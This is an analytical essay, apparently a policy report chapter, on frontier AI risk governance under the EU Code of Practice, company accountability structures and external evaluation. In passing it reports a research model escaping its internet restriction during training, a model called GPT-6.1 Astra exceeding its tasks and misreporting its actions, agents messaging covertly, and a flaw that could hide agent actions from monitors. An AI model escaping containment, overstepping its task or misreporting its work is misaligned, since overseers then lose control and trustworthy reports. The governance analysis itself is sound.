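The sum leaves out the possible failure of safeguards, because that uncertainty concerns the filter rather than the model's ability. Suppose the tier requires a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests, and the filter stops 97% in testing. If the company expects attackers to find tricks that lower that rate by 4 percentage points, the filter counts as stopping only 93%, which is below the requirement. The company could improve the filter, or restrict the model to vetted laboratories, and then assess the risk again.

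The size of the allowances can change the decision. With 3 points for improvement instead of 6, the total would be 49% and the company could release the model without the extra safeguards. Honest assessors could disagree about the right allowance, since a prompting technique discovered after release could count as either under-elicitation or improvement, and counting it as both would inflate the margin. But a company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the lower number. The best check is how accurate its past allowances were. If a company allowed 3 points last time and then saw a rise of 7, it can't credibly allow 3 again.

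### The reasons for going ahead

The company must set out this reasoning in its Model Report, which it must normally give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Code does not require the company to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders, such as independent evaluators, influenced the decision. Finally, it must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the invented example, these might be that a published trick gets more than 5% of dangerous requests past the filter, or that a customer connects the model to automated laboratory equipment.

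Those conditions may be the most useful part of the report. In them, the company commits in advance to what would change its mind, and the staff who monitor the model can see what to look for. If one of the conditions comes true, the company has to update the report. A vague condition, such as "a significant change in the threat landscape", would lose most of this benefit.

The rest of the report supplies the evidence:

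- **The model (Measure 7.1).** The company describes how it built the model, how people use it or will use it, and which versions it offers. It also sets out the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything.
- **Tests and safeguards (Measure 7.3).** The company gives all relevant results, explains how it scored them, and compares the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that officials can read what the model wrote. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.
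- **Outside reports (Measure 7.4).** The company attaches available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or explains why no outsider evaluated the model.
- **Wider changes (Measure 7.5).** The company reports anything about the model that changes the general picture of risk, such as a much more efficient training method or written reasoning that humans find harder to follow.

If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still submit an interim report on time, with its reasons for proceeding and the wider changes. The company publishes a summary only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the public may see much less. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny.

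A detailed justification of this kind resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several industries rely on safety cases, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced them. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that they suit frontier AI. Engineers developed the method for mature systems with well-understood hazards, and a safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. A long, well-argued document could therefore make a decision look safer than it is. This is also a risk with Model Reports, though releasing a model without stating the reasons would be worse.

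### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Campos and colleagues, whose proposal also supplied the benchmark for SaferAI's scores, want companies to connect tiers to harm explicitly. A company would first state how much risk it will tolerate. It would then choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger such as a test score. It would pair each with a key control indicator, a measurable sign that the safeguards work. In their fictional example, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must maintain a stated level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

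Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model without safeguards would have a 20% chance per year of causing such damage, and that this chance falls in proportion to the share of attacks the safeguards stop. To reduce it to 1%, the safeguards must stop 95% of attacks. If a more capable model raises the chance without safeguards to 40%, they must stop 97.5%. If the best available filter stops only 90%, the company can't meet its tolerance with either model, and Campos and colleagues say it must pause development.

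The Code requires measurable tiers but only a general description of the safeguards for each, so a company could meet a tier's requirements on paper by installing a filter. A control indicator would require the filter to stop a stated share of attacks. Campos and colleagues also want companies to track external indicators, such as rising use of language models by cybercriminals.

The weak point is the source of the 20%. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts. For example, specialists could identify which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large US company by 10 percentage points, and those tasks would become the test. This is better than choosing a benchmark simply because it already exists, but the answer is still an expert guess. Campos and colleagues concede that linking tasks to risk in this way remains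 difficult. They also note that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a company's main way to control them is to limit what its models can do.

### Who should set the tolerance?

The Code lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable but requires it to set its criteria beforehand. A signatory may still revise its framework, and the Code makes late changes visible to the AI Office but does not forbid them. CSET therefore overstates the safeguard when it says that setting criteria beforehand prevents a provider from bending them when a release is due.

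Companies should measure the risks of their own models, because they generally have the necessary access and tests that keep up with the models. Some argue that companies should therefore also set the limit on acceptable risk, since a limit is useful only if somebody can check a model against it. But how much risk other people should have to bear is not a technical question, so the ability to check a limit does not justify setting it. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of aircraft accidents, even though manufacturers know their own wings better than any official does.

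The argument for having public bodies decide how much risk is acceptable is that they answer to the people at risk. Most victims of an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid would be people outside the company, while the company earns the revenue from the release. Anyone who gains from a risk and bears little of the loss is likely to accept too much of it. Campos and colleagues also want regulators to set the limit, through democratically legitimate processes.

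Its premise about public bodies is the most doubtful. A government may want its own country's companies to stay ahead, or may lack staff who understand the tests. It may also be too cautious, since voters can blame it for a disaster but will rarely notice a medicine that nobody developed. These are reasons to design the public body carefully, but they don't remove the company's conflict of interest.

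Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Airlines fly enough hours to show whether a tolerance for accidents is realistic, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Campos and colleagues suggest starting with limits for described scenarios, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Nobody could verify that 10% directly either. Even so, a division of labour like aviation's seems better, because a public limit would at least force companies to defend their estimates against a figure they had not chosen. Until such a limit exists, Campos and colleagues want each company to state its own tolerance publicly, because its choice of safeguards implies one anyway.

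### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Suppose a competitor releases a model that knows as much about pathogens as the San Francisco company's model and has no filter. Some frameworks let a company lower its own safeguards in that situation. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

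The best argument for such a clause is that the filter no longer protects anybody. A would-be attacker refused by one model will turn to the other, while honest biologists still face the filter's false alarms and the careful company loses customers to its competitor. The Code accepts similar reasoning in one place, where it exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is freely available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

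This reasoning holds only where one model can substitute for another. An attacker needs just one unfiltered model, so a second may add little risk. Loss of control is different because a model that escapes its developer is dangerous whatever a competitor's model does, and two badly contained models are worse than one. Even for misuse, the justification can stop applying. If the competitor adds a filter a month later, the company that relaxed its own becomes the weak point.

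Ziosi and colleagues describe how total risk can rise when many companies reason this way. Each compares its model with a different baseline, often a competitor's model, and finds that it adds little risk. No single comparison reveals the rise in the total. A competitor clause takes its baseline from the least careful company, but relative standards need not have this effect. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the comparison can only hold safety steady or raise it.

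Such a clause is therefore defensible for misuse if it lapses when the competitor's safeguards improve and someone outside the company confirms that the two models are interchangeable. Commitment 4 contains no exception for competitors, so a signatory that invoked its clause would still have to convince the AI Office that the resulting risk was acceptable.

Anthropic faced the same pressure over stopping, and dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Its argument against pausing alone is stronger than the argument for relaxing a filter, because pausing hurts a company much more than keeping the filter does and doesn't slow its competitors. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise when faced with that prospect.

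### Stopping in practice

OpenAI, which has no comparable pledge, stopped work several times in the months that followed. Its Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

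In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new measures to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The framework did not clearly require a pause at that point, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and even for a Critical model the rule requires safeguards, which a company might be able to add while training continues. The Code fits the case better because its duty to act already applies when an unacceptable risk is foreseeable.

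On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it within days, with stronger safeguards. This was consistent with the framework, in which even the higher threshold triggers safeguards rather than a ban. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%.

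The next pause came after a research model in training, which should have had no internet access, got around that restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

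This halt went further than the framework's rule on development. If the research model was Critical, the rule would have required better safeguards for it, but not a general stop. Under the Code, the escape was a reason to reassess the risk of losing control, and OpenAI would have had to bring that risk back to an acceptable level before continuing, though it could have chosen how.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it restarted training. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year,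 including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself judged that the repairs made during the pause were sufficient.

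In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had escaped. It had planned to release Astra in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, which Mint describes as a choice between a model that persists with difficult tasks and one that stays within its limits.

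It is uncertain whether the Preparedness Framework required this decision. Deception and overstepping a task are not among its three tracked categories, and Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But the framework may have required the decision indirectly, because *Path to Astra* treats alignment and monitoring as part of the protection that a Critical model needs. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable at hacking as its predecessor, its tendency to exceed its instructions could have meant that the safeguards were inadequate, in which case the framework prohibited the release. OpenAI did not rely on this argument in its public explanation.

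One company withdrew its written promise to pause, while OpenAI did pause and seems to have gone beyond what its own framework clearly required. Written rules can still be useful, since OpenAI's thresholds at least identified Astra as a problem before its release. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume when it chooses. In November, OpenAI said that it was still pacing its work and now trained frontier models without live internet access. It requires a safety review before its own staff can use a model outside research, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the results.

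## Accountability inside the company

Whether a company holds back a risky model depends partly on who inside it can object to the release and who has to answer the objection. Recital 114 mentions accountability only as an example of good risk management, but Commitment 8 of the Code sets out specific roles for it.

Accountability means having to explain and justify decisions to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. It goes further than responsibility for a task. An engineer at the San Francisco company is responsible for running the pathogen tests properly, but the executive who releases the model based on those tests is accountable to the board for that decision, even if she didn't run the tests herself. Legal liability concerns who must pay after a breach of the law. Fines under the AI Act and SB 53 fall on the company, so an executive who ignored every warning could lose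 her job without having to pay either fine.

### The four roles in Commitment 8

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to clearly define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It names four roles and describes an arrangement presumed to meet this requirement.

| Role | Task | Holder in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
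| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product |
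| Assurance | Tell the board or independent council whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with a supporting team and outside help as appropriate |

The executives whose work creates a risk own it because they can do the most about it. A head of research, for example, can change a training run or move a deadline. The executive who monitors them must have a separate role, since anyone whose success depends on a launch is poorly placed to judge whether it is safe.

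The arrangement is optional. A company can distribute the roles differently if it can show that the result suits its structure, and the measure lists internal and external auditors only "if available". A company without an internal audit team therefore doesn't automatically fail, but it loses the benefit of the presumption unless it has an equivalent. Small and medium-sized companies get lighter terms. For instance, they can give oversight mainly to a single board member, and the board can do the periodic checking by approving the company's assessment of its framework.

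### The three lines model

The roles in Commitment 8 closely follow the "three lines" model, which companies in finance, aviation and other industries use to organise risk management. In the first line, the people who make and sell the product also manage its risks. The second line gives them expert help and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would fill each line at an AI developer. Commitment 8 doesn't name the model, but it shares Schuett's phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for the chain from executives down to operational managers.

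Schuett gives three reasons for AI developers to adopt the model. Risks can fall between teams because each assumes another is handling them. Some safeguards seem sound in design but fail in practice, and a team that built one may be slow to notice. Outside directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them, so they need an ally inside the company who doesn't report to those executives.

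Internal audit is a permanent unit that is independent of management, so a safety team's review of its own tests doesn't count. At an AI company, the auditors might check whether every evaluation in its safety framework took place on time, or look more broadly for dangers nobody had listed. Anthropic's published list of late and incomplete evaluations in 2024 is the kind of finding an internal auditor would take to the board.

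Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), argues for such a unit because dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone noticing. It also warns that the unit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people in it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, including how much technical information auditors should see and how often they should audit without obstructing the work. External auditors can't simply replace the unit because they know the company less well, may not see its secret projects, and usually examine it at a single moment.

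### A dispute over a release

Suppose the San Francisco company plans to release its model on 1 March. As in the earlier example, its framework requires a filter that stops at least 95% of dangerous biology requests, after the company subtracts a margin for new tricks to get past the filter. The filter stops 97% in testing. The head of product subtracts 2 percentage points, which leaves 95%, and wants to release the model. The chief risk officer subtracts 4 points, which leaves 93%, and objects.

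The head of product owns the risk. She may improve the filter or postpone the launch on her own authority, but she shouldn't decide whether the objection is sound. The chief risk officer makes his own assessment and can insist that it reach the people who decide. The Code doesn't give him a veto, although a company could. The head of internal audit doesn't vote on the release either. She checks how both sides arrived at their figures and finds that the filters on the company's last two models lost 3 and 5 points within months of release. The average loss of 4 points supports the risk officer.

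Under this company's framework, unresolved disputes go to the board's risk committee. The Code requires the committee to oversee the process but doesn't specify who must make each release decision, so at another company the chief executive might decide and the committee might hear only afterwards.

The committee can't weigh the 2-point shortfall against lost sales, because Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria. The committee can delay the launch, or restrict the model to vetted laboratories and have the risk assessed again. It can also side with the head of product, but the company must then explain the smaller allowance to the AI Office in the Model Report. To lower the required rate to 93%, the company would have to revise the framework and give its reasons in a changelog.

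If the head of product were also the chief risk officer, she would choose her allowance without dispute, the filter would pass, and the committee would see a model that met its target. The company would lose the presumption, because the arrangement described in the Code does not allow one person to hold both roles.

A risk officer who also ran internal audit would be checking their own assessments. Measure 8.1 doesn't expressly require the person who gives assurance to be separate from the executive who monitors. The three lines model does require this, because its second line is part of management and its third must be independent of management. A company could therefore stay close to the wording of the Code while losing much of the value of the audit.

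### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of who makes its release decisions, in an appendix to its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and the remaining risk, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. According to OpenAI, its leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot hold up a decision. The leadership appoints the group's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms.

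The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and where necessary the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the appendix guarantees the committee only "visibility into processes". It doesn't require every disputed release, or every recommendation the chief executive rejects, to go to the committee.

The advisory group serves as a second line but lacks the independence of one. The appendix doesn't bar the people who run research or product from membership, and advisers who displease the leadership can expect to lose their seats within a year. These rules may change when OpenAI finishes the rewrite described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

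On paper, the committee has more power than the appendix suggests. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured into a non-profit foundation and a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests besides its shareholders'. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* notes that the board of such a corporation normally decides how to weigh those interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, under which directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. The committee belongs to the foundation's board and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, gives this account and adds that OpenAI has not published the scope of the committee's right of approval.

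The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

Independence from the company is the weaker point. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees, although the agreements required a second such director within a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then joined the foundation's board and the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), so his appointment appears to meet the requirement. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026)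 states that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who says this publicly on joining is unlikely to simply approve management's proposals, though he is one member of a committee.

For EU purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework gives oversight to a different body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. That board can presumably refuse to place a model on the EU market, but a subsidiary's directors probably could not stop a training run in California. The published text of OpenAI's framework names neither an executive who monitors systemic risk nor an internal audit function. The fuller version that the AI Office receives may name both.

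### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic involves its board earlier than OpenAI does in some matters, such as changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which need the board's approval. Its release decisions work more like OpenAI's. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient, and had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Unlike OpenAI's advisers, the officer had a say in the decision.

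In October 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Schuett's sample structure puts a chief scientific officer in the first line, among the people whose work creates the risk. If the same person still holds both posts, Anthropic needs another executive in the monitoring role before it can rely on the Code's presumption. A young company probably combines the posts because a scientist who leads research may well understand the dangers better than a risk officer hired from a bank. But this also makes it hard for the company to tell when the scientist has misjudged them.

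The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework called for corporate governance bodies, such as two councils within Google DeepMind and one at Google, to approve the response when a model came near a dangerous capability level. Outsiders can't tell from this whether a council could stop a launch that the heads of product wanted. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has an internal audit department, but Schuett found in 2022 that such departments at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society.

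At Meta and xAI, ownership limits what any committee can do. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Either man has the power to replace directors who overrule him. Schuett's argument for informing the board rests on the opposite assumption, that the board can dismiss the chief executive. Commitment 8 applies to xAI but not to Meta, which didn't sign the Code.

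None of these arrangements shows outsiders how often an adviser objected to a release or how often the chief executive went ahead anyway. Outsiders could judge accountability better from those two numbers than from any chart of committees.

### Resources and risk culture

A risk officer needs staff to challenge others in the company, so Measure 8.2 requires the board and the executives to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to everyone with a role in managing systemic risk. The list includes computing power because a serious evaluation can need a lot of it, and the company could otherwise use the same chips to train its next model.

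OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although the restructuring agreements oblige the company to supply what the foundation reasonably needs. The committee may have staff whom OpenAI has never mentioned. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. If the report is right, it matters a good deal whether the team's former members now answer to executives with products to launch.

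Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven indicators as examples. Some are easy to check, such as whether the company tells staff every year about its whistleblower policy. Others require judgement, such as whether incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. The most useful may be anonymous surveys that ask whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. But a company could get good survey answers and still miss a warning if the concern doesn't reach someone who recognises its importance. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents that should have been working separately were exchanging messages, but did not grasp the significance at the time. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

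### Protection for whistleblowers

Suppose an analyst on the risk officer's staff learns that the committee never saw the 93% figure. She can tell the head of internal audit. If that fails, she may want to go outside the company, and her protection then depends on where she works and what she reports.

The last of the Code's seven indicators is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler punishments such as a hostile workplace. The indicator applies even if the company has broken no rule. But the Code is voluntary and lists the indicator only as an example of a healthy culture, so it gives the analyst no legal basis to sue.

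EU law protects workers who report infringements of the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to these infringements, so workers can report them either inside the company or directly to an authority. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had other reasons. Workers who go public are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Because the report must concern an infringement, a worker who believes that a model is dangerous but lawful has less protection.

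SB 53 covers some dangers without requiring an infringement, but it protects fewer people because it applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The analyst qualifies, while a colleague in marketing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The analyst may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

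SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a disclosure through it. They must share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives the board a source of information that doesn't depend on the executives' goodwill, which is much of what Schuett wanted from internal audit.

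### Do formal roles restrain a company under pressure?

Sceptics would say that a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch will find a way around its risk officer. Banking is a good place to look for evidence, because almost every bank uses the three lines model. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of those at financial institutions said their institution had adopted the model.

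Critics of the three lines of defence model in banking say that the first line is rewarded for taking risks, and that the second is too close to the first and often lacks the expertise to challenge it. Each line may also be less careful because it expects another to catch mistakes. A more awkward problem is that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

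It is unclear how much these weaknesses matter. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Scandals at companies that used the model count somewhat against it, though poor implementation might explain them. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 is a poor test because regulators began recommending the model widely only afterwards. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though this doesn't show that audits reduced accidents.

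The evidence on accountability at OpenAI is mixed. Staff who responded to suspicious agent activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After a server crash in July, the company resumed such evaluations within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the board's committee knew of the earlier warnings. In its first public account, OpenAI promised to take its completed review to the committee and the advisory group, which would be too late for either to prevent the attack.

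However, the two delays that Kolter described, and the autumn's pauses and shelved release, show that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its halt in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It is uncertain how much the formal roles contributed to these decisions, since by then the company had suffered a public and embarrassing failure, and executives might have stopped without any committee.

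Roles can't remove the pressure the sceptic describes, but they make it harder to give in to it unnoticed. If the San Francisco company overrules its risk officer, there will be a written objection, a decision by named directors and an explanation to the AI Office. If the filter then fails in April, those directors will have to account for what they knew in February. That is a real deterrent, provided the objection is written down.

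Internal objections probably won't be an effective check if the objector's career depends on the person being criticised. The main gap in Commitment 8 of the Code is therefore that it doesn't say who may appoint or dismiss the risk officer, even though it separates that job from the head of product's. It mentions "sufficient independence" for risk staff only as an indicator of a healthy culture. EU banking law is stricter and forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. An AI company could adopt the same rule without waiting for the Code to change.

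## Outside checks on the provider: evaluators, auditors and regulators

People outside a provider can criticise its decisions without risking their jobs, although they usually know less about it than its staff do. An evaluator tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. An auditor checks whether the provider follows its own policy. A regulator judges whether the provider has obeyed the law, and can compel it to answer questions and punish it for a breach.

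In the San Francisco company's dispute over its biology filter, an evaluator would try to get dangerous requests past the filter and count how many got through. An auditor would look for the chief risk officer's written objection and check that it reached the board's risk committee, as the framework requires. Neither could stop the release, but the European Commission could demand the test results and the reasons for the decision, and could ultimately order the company to take the model off the EU market.

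| | Evaluator | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The model, and whatever information the company supplies about it | Records, staff and decisions, as far as the contract or the law allows | Whatever the law lets them demand, including access to the model |
| Who pays | The company supplies access and resources; the evaluator may have its own funders | Normally the company | The public |
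| What follows from a bad finding | The company must take it into account, and the evaluator may publish it | A report, usually to the board; further consequences depend on the law | Orders, restrictions on the model, or a fine |

A good result on one check is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A company can follow a weak policy perfectly and still release a dangerous model, or skip half its promised tests and happen to release a safe one.

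### External evaluation before release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models before release, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience in testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see.

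An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. This definition doesn't clearly rule out the company paying the evaluator a fee, but a small testing firm that earned most of its income from one provider would struggle to meet it.

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access and resources as the company's own testers. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, which lets them see what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. The company must also supply relevant information, such as the system prompt and past test results, along with computing power and engineering support. It may not store or analyse the test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission,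 because it could use them to train the model to pass the test without making it safer.

The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so a company has to plan early. If the San Francisco company wants to release its model on Monday 1 March 2027 and has no evaluator yet, it could hold a public call from 4 to 29 January and have the winner test the model from 1 to 26 February. That schedule leaves no working days to negotiate a contract or fix any problems the evaluator finds.

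The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. There must also be no known difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk. A minor update could therefore be exempt for biological risk and still need an outside test for hacking.

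The weakness of this exemption is that the reference model need not have had an outside test either. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference. So can a model that was itself exempt, once the company has completed its full assessment and sent the AI Office the report. If each of five successive updates scores 1 point higher than the last, a company that compares each update only with its predecessor could find five negligible rises and overlook the total rise of 5 points. The Code requires a wide safety margin in such comparisons, which limits this drift but does not rule it out.

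The second exemption applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Without an outside test, the San Francisco company would have good reason to raise the 8-point margin it set earlier for abilities its own testers might miss.

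The company can release the model despite a bad finding from the evaluator, provided it can justify this to the AI Office. For example, the evaluator might report that the filter stops only 91% of dangerous requests, while the company still believes its own figure of 97%. The company must attach the evaluator's report to the Model Report, explain why it chose that evaluator, and describe what access the evaluator had. Alternatively, it can have the evaluator describe that access directly to the AI Office, which is better evidence than the company's own description.

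The company must hand over the evaluator's report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict contract could therefore keep some of it out of the Model Report, although the AI Office could use its formal powers to request the missing information from the company.

### Access and protection after release

Evaluators must still have access once the model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version it sells, to that version's written reasoning if available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too, but the exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator does not.

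Evaluators get free access to the model, but the Code doesn't require the company to pay for their work. A university laboratory, for example, might have to fund its testers' salaries itself. This protects the laboratory's independence, but it also means that the amount of testing depends on outside funding.

A company that dislikes a finding might sue the evaluator or close its account. Measure 3.5 forbids "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing results, as long as the evaluators:

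- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and collect as little as possible if they come across any;
- don't deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public;
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone, which doesn't prevent them from publishing on an agreed schedule;
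- follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The company could easily abuse the last condition if it could write any procedure it liked, so the Code lets it delay or block publication for no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator tells the San Francisco company on Monday 7 June 2027 that a new trick gets 12% of dangerous requests past the filter, the company can hold up publication until 19 July, leaving public holidays aside. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because the details would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether it is. A working method for getting around a biology filter would probably justify a longer delay, but a failure rate published without the method should not, even if it embarrasses the company.

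The protection has other limits. It is written for evaluators with this special access, so a researcher who tests the model uninvited through an ordinary account can't clearly rely on it. It also doesn't explicitly cover commercial consequences. A company can stop inviting a critical evaluator back without suing them or cutting off their access, and other evaluators will notice. The published selection criteria help a little, because a rejected applicant can point to them. Since the Code is voluntary, an evaluator who suffers retaliation can complain to the AI Office but can't sue the company for breaching the Code.

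### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works alongside staff for months could see things that tests of a finished model miss. For example, OpenAI's staff judged in June that they did not need to stop an evaluation despite suspicious agent activity. Testing the model would not have revealed that judgement, but an evaluator in the discussion could have challenged it.

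However, embedded evaluators may become less willing to criticise the people they assess, because they share an office with them and need their goodwill to see the next document. The arrangement would be more convincing if the companies said publicly who the evaluators are, what they may see, whom they may warn, and whether they can publish without permission.

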